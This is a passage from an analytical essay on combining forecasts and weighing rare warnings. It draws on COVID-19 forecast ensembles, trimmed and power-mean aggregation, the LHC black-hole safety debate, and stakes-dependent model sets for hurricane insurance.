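Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the share of outcomes inside the 95 percent intervals fell below half. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the actual number of cases was outside the ensemble's interval for most locations, even one week ahead.

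Ray and colleagues report that at most two teams accurately predicted the growth in cases at the start of new waves. This supports the claim that warnings of rare events tend to come from a minority of models, and a median gives such a small minority almost no influence.

But the successful teams changed from one wave to the next. In July 2021 a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one to predict the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. A few weeks later it had the worst, because it predicted continued growth as the wave began to recede. JHUAPL-Bucky was one of the few models to predict the rise of Omicron, but its forecasts were too high near the peak. Its forecasts of deaths often ranked in either the top or the bottom quarter, and its 95 percent intervals contained only 63 percent of outcomes.

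The best candidate for a consistently good minority is LNQ-ens1, which combined three machine-learning models using weights that its team chose by hand each week. Lopez and colleagues found that its intervals were close to the right width in every phase of the epidemic. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so nobody knows whether it would have predicted the Delta or Omicron waves.

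There were also many false alarms. Several forecasts for Florida and Texas predicted exponential growth that never happened, and they looked very much like the few that later got Omicron right. Ray and colleagues therefore warn that an automatic outlier filter could remove correct forecasts along with faulty ones. They don't count how often a lone prediction of growth came true, but someone could do so using the Hub's public archive.

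The Hub also tried screening teams by their record, using only the ten with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and giving the better ones more weight. For deaths, this ensemble beat the plain median almost every week, and the Hub adopted it in November 2021. Between May 2021 and March 2022, its average score for cases was about 2,400 points worse than the plain median's. It had started to give Karlen-pypm a lot of weight just as that model's forecasts went wrong. In a later test on past data, limiting any one team to 20 or 30 percent of the weight greatly reduced the problem.

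Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by a few weeks, so a team could predict a rise in deaths from a rise in cases. Case forecasters had no early sign as good, and a team's recent accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would forecast when the trend changed.

### When trimming makes a forecast overconfident

The Hub could also have pooled the teams' probabilities instead of combining their quantiles. Suppose nine teams each give a 95 percent interval of 900 to 1,100 cases, and a tenth team expects a surge, with an interval of 4,500 to 5,500.

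| Method | Upper limit of the combined 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Median of the upper limits | 1,100 |
| Mean of the upper limits | 1,540 |
| Pooled probabilities | about 5,170 |

The pool gives the tenth team's surge a 10 percent probability, so only the pool's interval extends to it. The 5,170 figure assumes that each team's forecast follows a bell curve. Ray and colleagues note that a pool would show more uncertainty when teams disagree, but that extreme forecasts would affect it too, so the Hub would probably have to screen them.

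Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, studied a different weakness of pools, which doesn't depend on faulty submissions. If forecaster $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, an equally weighted pool has variance

$$\text{average of the } \sigma_i^2 + \text{variance of the } \mu_i.$$

The second term grows as forecasters disagree more. If each forecaster is already well calibrated, the pool is underconfident, with intervals that are too wide. The paper's remedy is exterior trimming, which drops the forecasts with the lowest and highest means.

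When forecasters are individually overconfident and mostly agree, however, both terms are small and the pool's intervals are too narrow. Exterior trimming would narrow them further. In this case the paper suggests interior trimming, which drops the middle forecasts and keeps the extremes.

Suppose five forecasters expect 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 deaths respectively, each with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1,000.

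| Forecasts kept | Standard deviation of the pool | Chance of more than 7,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1,730 | 1 in 210 |
| 2, 3 and 4 (exterior trimming) | 1,290 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 (interior trimming) | 1,870 | 1 in 170 |

The expected number of deaths is 3,000 in every row. Exterior trimming gives the forecast the right width if the pool's typical error is about 1,300 deaths, and interior trimming does if it is about 1,900. Exterior trimming also cuts the forecast probability of a very bad outcome by a factor of ten. A forecaster might never find out whether that was a mistake, because events that rare have very little effect on overall calibration.

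Jose and colleagues found that trimmed pools can outperform untrimmed ones on surveys of professional economic forecasters in the United States and Europe. *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* uses a theoretical model to show that when individual forecasts are overconfident and fit past data too closely, the mean's intervals contain the outcome too often and the median's too rarely. The paper recommends a trimmed average as a compromise.

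COVID-19 case forecasts at the start of a surge look more like the overconfident group. Most teams' intervals were too narrow, and few teams expected rapid growth. Lopez and colleagues found that the baseline, which always predicted a flat trend, beat most teams when cases were growing simply because its intervals were wider. Exterior trimming would probably have made a pool of those forecasts worse.

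Extreme forecasts can improve an average even when they are wrong. In *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, Wang, Kang and Li give an example with forecasts of −5, 1, 2 and 4 and a true value of 0. Dropping −5, the least accurate forecast, leaves an average of 2.33. Dropping 2 instead leaves an average of 0, because the errors cancel. Their method drops forecasts based on their past errors and how much they add to the group's variety, which makes it closer to screening. On 103,826 data series, it lowered the average error by about 3 percent, but the share of outcomes inside the prediction intervals fell from 93.3 to 92.1 percent.

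### Giving extreme forecasts more influence

Collard, Gentine and Zheng (2025), in *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction*, did the reverse of trimming. They trained a neural network to forecast air temperature and ran it 50 times with random noise in the input to produce 50 slightly different forecasts, or members. They counted a day as extreme if its temperature exceeded a chosen quantile of the usual temperatures for that place and time of year.

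Each member's score $s_i$ is the quantile it predicts, from 0 to 1. The power mean of $n$ members is

$$s = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary mean. As $p$ grows, the highest scores count for more, and the result approaches the maximum. The table compares two days with ten members each.

| Members' scores | Ordinary mean | Power mean, $p=18.3$ | Maximum |
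|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.50, one at 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| All ten at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The ordinary mean ranks the second day as more likely to be a heat extreme, but the power mean ranks the first day higher. Collard and colleagues didn't use the maximum because it would raise too many false alarms in an ensemble with many members.

They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen extreme day gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. In week-ahead forecasts of the hottest 10 percent of temperatures, the best value of $p$ was about 18.3. On the data used to choose $p$, this value improved the measure by 2.67 percent compared with averaging the members' temperatures. On separate data from 2015 to 2018, the power mean also outperformed averaging at every threshold, and its advantage grew as the threshold rose.

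This is evidence that extreme members contain useful information, but it doesn't show that they should get more weight than the others. Averaging the temperatures hides how much the members disagree. Counting the members above the 90 percent threshold, which gives every member the same weight, would also rank the first day in the table higher, with one out of ten against none. Collard and colleagues don't report how the power mean compares with such a count.

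The experiment also avoided the problem that made the Hub switch to a median. All 50 members came from one network, so no outside team could submit a faulty forecast, whether by mistake or on purpose. With a $p$ of 18.3, a single bad submission near 1 would dominate the result every time. The measure also depends only on how the days rank, so a power mean can do well on it without giving a usable probability, which a planner would need to weigh a false alarm against a missed heat wave.

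### What average scores leave out

Most weeks in an epidemic resemble the week before, so these weeks dominate any average that counts weeks equally. For example, a forecaster's 95 percent intervals might contain the outcome in 97 percent of ordinary weeks but only 40 percent of surge weeks. If one week in ten is a surge, the overall figure would be about 91 percent, which looks fairly good.

The weighted interval score gives large waves more influence because it measures errors in numbers of cases or deaths. But a forecast that is 1,000 cases too low scores about the same as one that is 1,000 too high, although running out of hospital beds is usually much worse than having beds to spare.

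Scoring only the surges isn't a good solution either. Cramer and colleagues point out that it may reward models that regularly predict dramatic changes, even when none occur. A fair count has to include the false alarms, as with the tsunami warnings, and good forecasters of rare events are hard to identify for the same reason.

The amount of data needed depends on the stakes. In the ten-model example, the agent should ignore a lone warning only if its chance of being right is below 1 in 1,001. To be 95 percent confident of that from experience alone, the agent would need about 3,000 independent warnings of the same kind, all of them false. Collard and colleagues had roughly five million local forecasts for each year of data, and about a tenth of those days counted as extreme at their 90 percent threshold. The Hub had far fewer independent trials because a wave usually hits many states at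 once, but it still covered several waves. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be only one or two warnings and no past outcomes to score them against.

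## The claim that the Large Hadron Collider could make dangerous black holes

People can judge a warning with no track record only by examining the reasoning behind it. In 2008, when the physics laboratory CERN was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, physicists did this with the claim that the LHC might make a black hole that could destroy Earth.

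CERN designed the LHC to smash protons together at energies of up to 14 trillion electronvolts (14 TeV). That is about the energy of two colliding mosquitoes, concentrated in a space far smaller than an atom. Under ordinary gravity, these collisions can't make a black hole. But in some theories with small extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes so strong at short distances that the LHC could make microscopic black holes, perhaps as many as one a second. Physicists mostly expect such a hole to vanish in about $10^{-27}$ seconds by giving off Hawking radiation, the particles that black holes should emit according to quantum theory. But nobody had directly observed this radiation, and a hole that didn't decay might settle inside Earth and absorb the planet.

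### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, often hit Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that more than $3 \times 10^{22}$ cosmic rays had struck Earth with at least the LHC's collision energy. The LHC would produce about $10^{17}$ collisions in each of its two main detectors over its planned life. By this count, cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth and a billion on the Sun.

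A difference in speed weakens the comparison with cosmic rays. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a heavy particle they create may move slowly enough to stay in Earth. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and may pass through the planet.

Earth's survival is also biased evidence about whether such collisions are safe. Ord and colleagues describe a 2005 paper in which the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. People would therefore see an intact Earth even if the collisions were dangerous and they had just been very lucky.

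### From Earth to white dwarfs

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) addressed the speed problem by supposing in turn that each reason for safety was wrong.

1. The holes should decay. In quantum theory an object decays unless some conserved quantity prevents it, and a hole made from ordinary particles has none that ordinary particles couldn't carry away.
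2. Suppose they don't decay. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. Electric forces would stop charged holes from cosmic rays inside Earth, or inside the Sun if they were heavier than about 7 TeV. Both bodies have lasted for billions of years, so stable charged holes must be harmless.
3. Suppose the holes also lose their charge. Those from cosmic rays would then pass through Earth and the Sun, while a few from the LHC might be slow enough for Earth's gravity to hold. Their growth depends on the distance below which gravity departs from its ordinary form. If this is less than about 20 nanometres, even the fastest possible growth would take longer than the Sun will last.
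4. Suppose the distance is larger, so that a hole could consume Earth sooner. White dwarfs are burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of Earth, dense enough to stop even fast, neutral holes. Cosmic rays would have left thousands of holes in each one within ten million years. The holes would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

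The white dwarf argument covers any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so it overlaps with the calculation for Earth. The table gives the results by number of dimensions, including time.

| Dimensions | Shortest time to consume Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | similar (white dwarf) |
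| 7 | 6 billion years or more | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 to 11 | about 100 billion years | 10 million years (neutron star) |

Neutron stars are far denser than white dwarfs, but their magnetic fields drain energy from incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit a companion star. Cosmic rays would hit the companion and make neutral black holes, which would travel into the neutron star. This evidence is less certain because it depends on how many cosmic rays are protons and how many are heavier nuclei.

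The calculations used the fastest growth estimate for Earth and the slowest for the stars. Even so, a black hole would grow about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in Earth. One that would take five billion years to consume Earth would consume the star in roughly 260,000 years.

The evidence from white dwarfs also avoids survival bias. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through Earth, so if such holes were dangerous, people would still be here to notice that there were no old white dwarfs.

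### A black hole that would leave the stars intact

In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), Rainer Plaga, a physicist in Bonn, described a scenario that this evidence doesn't rule out. He started from a 2002 model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes radiate much less than usual and so live longer. In his main example, a hole inside Earth grows to a kilogram in under three milliseconds. By then its radiation is strong enough to hold back incoming matter, so the hole takes in only as much as it radiates and stops growing. It gives off about $5 \times 10^{16}$ watts, 1,300 times the heat flowing out of Earth's interior and equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb exploding every second.

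The same hole would hardly affect a white dwarf. It would give off about a ten-thousandth of the heat the star already loses, and would take more than ten billion times the star's present age to consume it. Old white dwarfs would therefore look the same as they do now.

Giddings and Mangano considered only black holes above a minimum mass, because theory can't reliably describe lighter ones. Plaga's second argument, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), was that this might be a good assumption for pure research but not for analysing the risk of a disaster. Lighter holes might interact less with matter and escape from white dwarfs.

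Plaga's main scenario resembles a contrived model, since it fits all past observations and predicts disaster only in an untried case. But it had some independent support. Casadio and Harms had published their model years earlier, and Plaga noted that their approach can avoid the violations of energy conservation that arise in the standard one. He proposed modest precautions, suggesting that CERN raise the collision energy in steps of about a factor of two, analyse more than the planned one in ten million collisions, and stop the machine at any sign of a long-lived hole. Like the spare pump motors at Fukushima, these precautions could be worthwhile even for someone who doubted the model.

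### The disputed formula

Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied within weeks in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, pointing out that the power of Hawking radiation is inversely proportional to the square of a hole's radius. Plaga's hole, with a radius of about $10^{-7}$ metres, should emit about 0.1 microwatts, roughly $10^{23}$ times less than his figure.

They traced the difference to a formula that gives the radiated power in terms of mass. The formula works only if mass and radius are related as in ordinary four-dimensional gravity, where a one-kilogram hole has a radius of about $10^{-27}$ metres. Plaga applied it to a much larger hole, which greatly overstated the power. The result also contradicted his premise, because the hole was supposed to radiate less than usual and instead radiated far more.

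In a later version, Plaga answered that he hadn't calculated the power this way. He had used Casadio and Harms's formula, in which power is proportional to mass, and had used the four-dimensional formula only to fix the power at one mass, $M_N$. In his view, Giddings and Mangano had simply assumed the standard theory.

This answer seems to leave much of the objection standing, because the power at $M_N$ sets the scale for every other mass. If $P_4$ is the four-dimensional formula, the power of a hole of mass $M$ is

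$$P(M) = \frac{M}{M_N}\,P_4(M_N) \propto \frac{M}{M_N^3}.$$

Plaga acknowledged that the right value of $M_N$ was unknown. In his example, his equations allow anything from about 0.5 kilograms to $4 \times 10^{20}$, and he chose 190,000. Near the bottom of this range, a hole evaporates before it can grow. Near the top, where the four-dimensional formula clearly applies, a hole radiates almost nothing, so it would also consume white dwarfs, and the survival of white dwarfs would rule it out. A hole is dangerous only at values in between, where it is doubtful that the formula applies.

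The inventors of the model also disagreed with Plaga. He reports that Casadio, Harms and a colleague studied the same question in 2009 and argued against catastrophic growth because they considered values of $M_N$ above 10,000 kilograms physically unreasonable. Plaga objected that experiments still allowed larger values, and he may have been right. But the inventors' judgement is some evidence against his scenario, just as AE5's change of mind was evidence in the earthquake dispute.

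Giddings and Mangano don't address the lighter holes in their comment. Neutron stars reduce this problem, since a hole crossing one passes through roughly 30,000 times as much matter as it would in a white dwarf. A hole that interacted ten times more weakly than expected might escape from a white dwarf but would still stop in a neutron star. However, the evidence from neutron stars is less certain than the evidence from white dwarfs.

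### The chance that the safety argument is flawed

CERN's safety review concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns" about new particles from the LHC. Its case on stable black holes relied heavily on Giddings and Mangano's paper, and Mangano was also one of the review's five authors, so the two documents aren't independent checks. Neither gives a probability that black holes would cause a disaster. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at an Oxford conference.

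Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments applies directly to such a figure. Let $f$ be the chance that the safety argument is flawed, $r$ the risk of catastrophe if it is sound, and $d$ the risk if it is flawed. The total risk is then

$$r\,(1-f) + d f.$$

With the first section's figures of one in a billion for $r$ and one in a thousand for both $f$ and $d$, this gives

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}.$$

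Replacing one in a billion with $10^{-40}$ would lower the total only from 1.001 to 1.000 in a million. To reduce it further, someone would have to show that a flaw is less likely or would be less dangerous.

Putting the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. RHIC, an earlier collider in the United States, had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom found that its safety case ignored the survival bias.

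Ord and colleagues suppose that the LHC may cause at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and concluded that CERN's report should not be the final word on the LHC's safety.

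They were right to ask for a justification, but 0.15 percent may be easier to justify than it sounds. Most errors in a safety argument don't make the danger real. After Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the survival bias, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Similarly, if the white dwarf calculation is wrong, a disaster still requires suitable extra dimensions, holes that don't decay, and some way for them to lose their charge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances of these are 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The chance of all three is then 1 in 100,000, and if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 6.5. But a single deep mistake about quantum theory could remove several safeguards at once, so multiplying the chances may understate the risk.

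### Whether this reasoning forbids everything

Any argument might be flawed, including an argument that it is safe to drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it and not dropping it seem equally likely to cause that disaster, and the expected losses cancel, as in the symmetry objection.

This reply is weaker for the LHC. Physicists had described how running it might cause a disaster, but there was no similar account of how leaving it off might. The risk therefore has to be estimated, but it doesn't automatically rule out running the collider, because better arguments can lower the estimate. Suppose a second, independent argument also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is still one in a thousand, the total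 risk falls from about one in a million to two in a billion.

Ord and colleagues also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the original estimate of one in a billion is right, the weighted average of the two estimates is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original.

### Evidence that didn't require running the risk

Physicists had better reasons to reject these warnings than how extreme they were. For black holes that simply grow, they had evidence from white dwarfs, which have survived comparable collisions for a billion years. Nobody can test the heater's disaster model without turning the dial to 9, but observing white dwarfs can greatly reduce the weight of a collider disaster model while the collider is still off.

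That evidence can't count against Plaga's main scenario, which predicts that white dwarfs will look normal. The case against it depends on the faulty step that Giddings and Mangano found in the calculation. Rejecting a model for such an error is still screening, but it requires people who can follow the physics, and Mangano worked at the laboratory whose machine was in question. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess a risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work.

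### What years of safe operation can show

The LHC has since run for years without a disaster. This is good evidence against Plaga's main scenario, in which a black hole captured by Earth would release as much energy as a large nuclear bomb within a second. If the explosion were local, many people would survive to report it. For a disaster that killed everyone at once, the collider's record has the same survival bias as Earth's.

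Under the six-dimensional model, a captured black hole would need at least tens of thousands of years to consume Earth. A quiet first few decades is therefore almost as likely under that model as under the standard theory, so it hardly changes their relative weights. The survival of white dwarfs is much stronger evidence against slow-growing holes, because these stars have been exposed to cosmic rays for far longer than a hole would need to consume them.

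## Hurricane insurance and model sets that grow with the stakes

CERN had to decide about one machine, but an insurer uses the same models for thousands of decisions, from trivial ones to ones large enough to bankrupt it. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, argue that the insurer should consult more of its models when more is at stake. A company could then ignore a minority model when insuring one house but have to take it seriously when insuring a whole city.

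### Thirteen models of hurricane landfall

Insurers that cover hurricane damage on the US Atlantic coast usually buy models from specialist firms. One leading firm, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), combines 13 models to predict how often hurricanes will reach land. RMS doesn't publish all the details, so Roussos and colleagues pieced together the list of models from several publications.

The simplest of the four models works directly from past landfalls. Another starts from the storms that form in the Atlantic and estimates what share will reach the coast. The other two are versions of these that also include sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific Oceans, which affect winds over the Atlantic.

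RMS then added two variants of each, which differ in how they explain a quiet period in the 1970s and 1980s. The "Shift" variants treat it as part of a natural cycle and use tree rings to estimate the chance that the Atlantic will turn quiet again. The "Active Baseline" variants attribute it to particles in the air, mainly from volcanoes. They don't allow for a return to quiet conditions, so they predict more landfalls. The thirteenth model, included for comparison, assumes that hurricanes are equally frequent in every period.

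RMS takes an average of all 13 models, weighted by how well each would have predicted hurricane activity in successive five-year periods over the past 50 years. RMS's own *A weight on your mind* (2013) warned users of such models that blindly averaging losses doesn't automatically improve the results, especially with so few models.

### What the average leaves out

If half the models give a 1 percent yearly chance of a hurricane and the other half give 3 percent, the average is 2 percent, the same as if every model gave 2 percent. Roussos and colleagues object that an insurer that maximises expected value would treat these two cases the same, although the spread in the first shows how little scientists know.

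This is true of a single contract for a single year. Over longer periods the spread does matter, even to a Bayesian. In the divided case, the chance of a hurricane in both of two given years is

$$\frac{0.01^2 + 0.03^2}{2} = 0.0005,$$

compared with 0.0004 when all the models agree. An insurer would notice this if it ran the whole calculation under each model and averaged at the end. So this part of the complaint is really about averaging too early.

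The weights are harder to defend. The standard database contains about 300 storms, only a third of them major hurricanes. British regulators require that insurers fail no more than once in 200 years, but there are at most 120 years of usable records. Suppose one model gives a town a 0.7 percent chance of a hurricane each year and another gives it 1.4 percent. Going 120 years without a hurricane would be only about 2.3 times as likely under the first model as under the second. Experts also disagree about which of the more than 50 ways of scoring and checking forecasts to use. The popular Brier score hardly distinguishes between predictions of very unlikely events.

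Some underwriters distrust the average so much that they multiply it by a safety factor. Roussos and colleagues report that managers far removed from the modelling usually choose this factor and have no principled way to do so.

### Letting the stakes select the set

Their alternative comes from the decision theorist Brian Hill, who in *Confidence and decision* (2013) imagines a governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes might damage nearby maize. Experts disagree somewhat, but the governor accepts that the chance of damage is at most 1 in 100,000 and approves the factory. The governor then considers a plan to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The chance that its pollen reaches other farms is the same, because it depends on the same winds, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. He relied on the experts' figure for the factory,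 but he isn't sure enough of it to rely on it for the maize.

Hill thinks this is reasonable, and his theory turns it into a procedure.

1. The agent arranges probability distributions in nested sets, each inside the next. The smallest set supports precise claims that the agent holds with little confidence. The larger sets support vaguer claims that it holds with more.
2. The agent measures the stakes of the decision, for example by the worst outcome it could have.
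3. A "cautiousness coefficient" assigns a set to each level of stakes. Higher stakes never select a smaller set.
4. The agent applies a rule such as maxmin, using only the distributions in the selected set.

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares the sets to groups within a scientific community, with the leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers. A claim that only the leading scientists accept may be enough for a minor decision.

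*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) gives a version of the theory for Bewley's unanimity rule. In this version, an agent has a definite preference only if it holds under every distribution in the set selected by the stakes. A minority model in the outer sets can therefore prevent a definite preference in grave decisions but not in small ones.

### Pricing a single contract

Roussos and colleagues test the idea on an invented insurer that plans to sell one contract, which pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale. Ten models give a chance between 0.61 and 0.92 percent, with the best-scoring model at 0.70 percent. The insurer starts with that model and adds the others in order of score. It needs at least five models for medium confidence and nine for high confidence.

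This contract would be the insurer's whole business, so a hurricane could ruin the company. But nobody's life depends on the decision, and Roussos and colleagues rate the stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that the insurer requires only medium confidence at those stakes. The five best models give estimates from 0.68 to 0.76 percent, and the insurer uses the highest. The minimum price is the expected payout plus $5,000 to cover the cost of holding capital.

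| Method | Chance of a hurricane | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 |
| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |

Roussos and colleagues don't calculate the high-confidence price, but it follows from their figures. They present the medium-confidence price as a principled middle course between the average and the arbitrary doubling. But the insurer reached that price by ignoring the four models that predicted the most hurricanes, in a decision that could end its business. The method allows a company facing ruin to take its most pessimistic models into account, but doesn't require it to. Whether the company does so depends on the cautiousness coefficient, which Roussos and colleagues regard as a subjective attitude.

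### A small contract and a ruinous one

The effect is easier to see with a real outlier. Suppose an insurer has $50 million in capital and ten models of the yearly chance that a hurricane destroys a coastal town. Nine models give between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, averaging 1 percent, and the tenth, in which the insurer has least confidence, gives 4 percent. The insurer uses the smallest set of models for possible losses below $1 million, the largest set for losses that could use up its capital, and the middle set otherwise. The table shows the lowest price that covers the expected payout in the worst case, ignoring other costs.

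| Set | Yearly chance | Price of a $100,000 contract | Price of a $50 million contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.9–1.1% | $1,100 | $550,000 |
| Middle | 0.8–1.2% | $1,200 | $600,000 |
| Largest | 0.8–4% | $4,000 | $2 million |

The insurer will sell the small contract for $1,100 but won't sell the large one for less than $2 million. The tenth model completely determines the price of the large contract but doesn't affect the price of the small one.

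This is a good answer to the critics of trimming insofar as they worry about catastrophes, because the insurer drops the outlier only where being wrong would cost little. But for small decisions, nested sets can be less cautious than plain averaging. If all ten models deserve equal weight, the average chance is 1.3 percent, and the insurer loses $200 on average each time it sells the small contract for $1,100.

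An agent whose model set grows with the stakes can be much more cautious about large decisions. The price of the large contract would still be $2 million even if the tenth model deserved a credence of one in a million, because the sets record which distributions the agent trusts more, but not how much more.

It is also debatable whether a decision deserves more caution merely because it is larger. Hill gives a version of the governor's problem in which the small project gains $10,000 or loses $1 million, and the large one gains $10 million or loses $1 billion. Expected value favours each project as long as the chance of loss is below 1 in 101. For the small project, Hill's governor relies on the experts' figure of 1 in 100,000 and accepts. For the large one, he uses the only upper limit on the chance of loss that he is certain of, 1 in 100. At that chance the project loses $100,000 on average,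 so he refuses. But if the experts are right, refusing costs almost $10 million on average, so the cost of excessive caution has grown by the same factor of 1,000 as the cost of a disaster.

An insurer has a better reason than the governor to treat large losses differently, because a bankrupt company can't earn the money back later. Ordinary expected utility theory can account for this by counting bankruptcy as worse than the loss of the money alone. Hill has to argue that some extra caution is still reasonable even after this adjustment, and that argument rests mostly on the intuition that the governor's choices make sense.

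### One threshold for every decision

Hill credits the first theory of this general kind to Gärdenfors and Sahlin's *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1982). In their theory, each probability distribution has a degree of "epistemic reliability", which reflects how well the agent's information supports it. The agent keeps the distributions above a chosen threshold and applies maxmin to them.

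With a single threshold for every decision, the insurer in the example has no good choice. If the threshold excludes the tenth model, the insurer will risk its entire capital for $600,000. If it includes the tenth model, every small contract will cost at least $4,000, and customers will probably go elsewhere. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Bradley (2024) objects to fixed sets in general on similar grounds, because large sets lead to prices and capital reserves that aren't commercially viable, and a cut-off for reliability risks being arbitrary.

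Gärdenfors and Sahlin's ranking would allow an agent to change the threshold to suit the decision. Hill adds a rule for changing it. Someone must still decide which set of models goes with which stakes, so the rule replaces one arbitrary cut-off with several. These cut-offs are at least consistent across decisions, and the insurer can set them before it knows which model they will exclude.

### Who ranks the models

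Bradley has scientists rank the sets by the evidence and the decision-maker choose how much confidence to require. This division is sensible, but the ranking is the hardest part. Hill explicitly sets aside how confidence relates to evidence. Hill (2022) later uses confidence rankings to explain how beliefs should change in response to contrary evidence, but an insurer still needs a ranking to start from.

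Roussos and colleagues call this the major research question for their approach and offer a series of fallbacks. If the insurer can identify the best model and reliably rank the rest, it should add them in that order. If it can identify only the best model, it should add the others in order of how close their predictions are to that model's. If it can't identify a best model, it can build intervals around the average of all the models, though adding copies of one model would then shift the centre.

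Roussos and colleagues think hurricane models probably fall into the second group, because the scores are so unreliable. For small decisions, the method then amounts to trimming. The tenth model in the example would come last because it predicts 4 percent, however good its evidence. They acknowledge that a model's distance from the best one needn't reflect how strong it is. The problem doesn't show up in their own ten models, because the ones with worse scores also happen to be further from the best one.

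In the worst case, nobody can justify any ranking of the models, and even the full range of their predictions warrants only low confidence. An important decision then requires a range wider than the predictions span. Roussos and colleagues admit that there may be little to guide the choice of this range, which could include every probability from 0 to 1. An insurer that applied maxmin to it would treat the hurricane as certain and charge $100,000 for $100,000 of cover.

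### Many small contracts

An insurer could also take on a ruinous risk through a series of small decisions. Suppose it sells 500 of the small contracts in the same town at $1,100 each. It collects $550,000, and one hurricane would cost it $50 million. This is the same risk as the large contract, for which it would have demanded $2 million, but the insurer took it on without using the tenth model.

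Hill notes a similar pattern in his theory. An agent may prefer each bet in a long series to the slightly smaller one before it, but have no definite preference between the last bet and not betting. He accepts this and weakens the usual requirement that preferences be transitive.

In practice, an insurer can measure the stakes by everything it has already sold. Bradley sets capital reserves this way, requiring the company to hold enough that the chance of ruin stays below a limit under every distribution in its chosen set. In his example, an insurer that considers three loss curves needs about $10 million, while a reinsurer that relies on one of them needs about $8 million. But for simplicity he keeps the required level of confidence constant, so his formulas don't yet show how it should rise as the company grows. The total would be much harder to calculate for agents whose small risks add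 up in less obvious ways.

### Claims that admit themselves

If the set of models depends on the stakes, the agent has to measure the stakes first. That is easy when the models disagree only about probabilities. An insurer can't pay out more than $100,000 on a $100,000 contract, whether the chance of a hurricane is 1 percent or 90 percent. So an extreme landfall rate doesn't raise the stakes, at least if the insurer measures them by the worst outcome.

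The difficulty arises when models disagree about which outcomes are possible. Suppose someone proposes an eleventh model, in which selling a particular $100,000 contract has a 10 percent chance of provoking a lawsuit that bankrupts the insurer. The worst outcome is now ruin, so the stakes are high enough to require the largest set of models. If that set includes the eleventh model, maxmin bases the decision on it, and the insurer refuses to sell. The eleventh model affects the decision because its prediction is so extreme. A less extreme model with the same support would have had no influence on such a small contract.

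Hill's definition of the worst outcome offers some protection. It ignores any state of the world that makes no difference to the agent's preferences, and in his model these are the states that every distribution in the ranking gives zero probability. The lawsuit therefore can't raise the stakes unless a distribution that allows for it is already in the ranking. But someone still has to decide which models may enter the ranking, and that decision can't depend on the stakes. Roussos and colleagues assume that their ten models cover all the major scientific views, and they don't discuss claims that raise the stakes by themselves.

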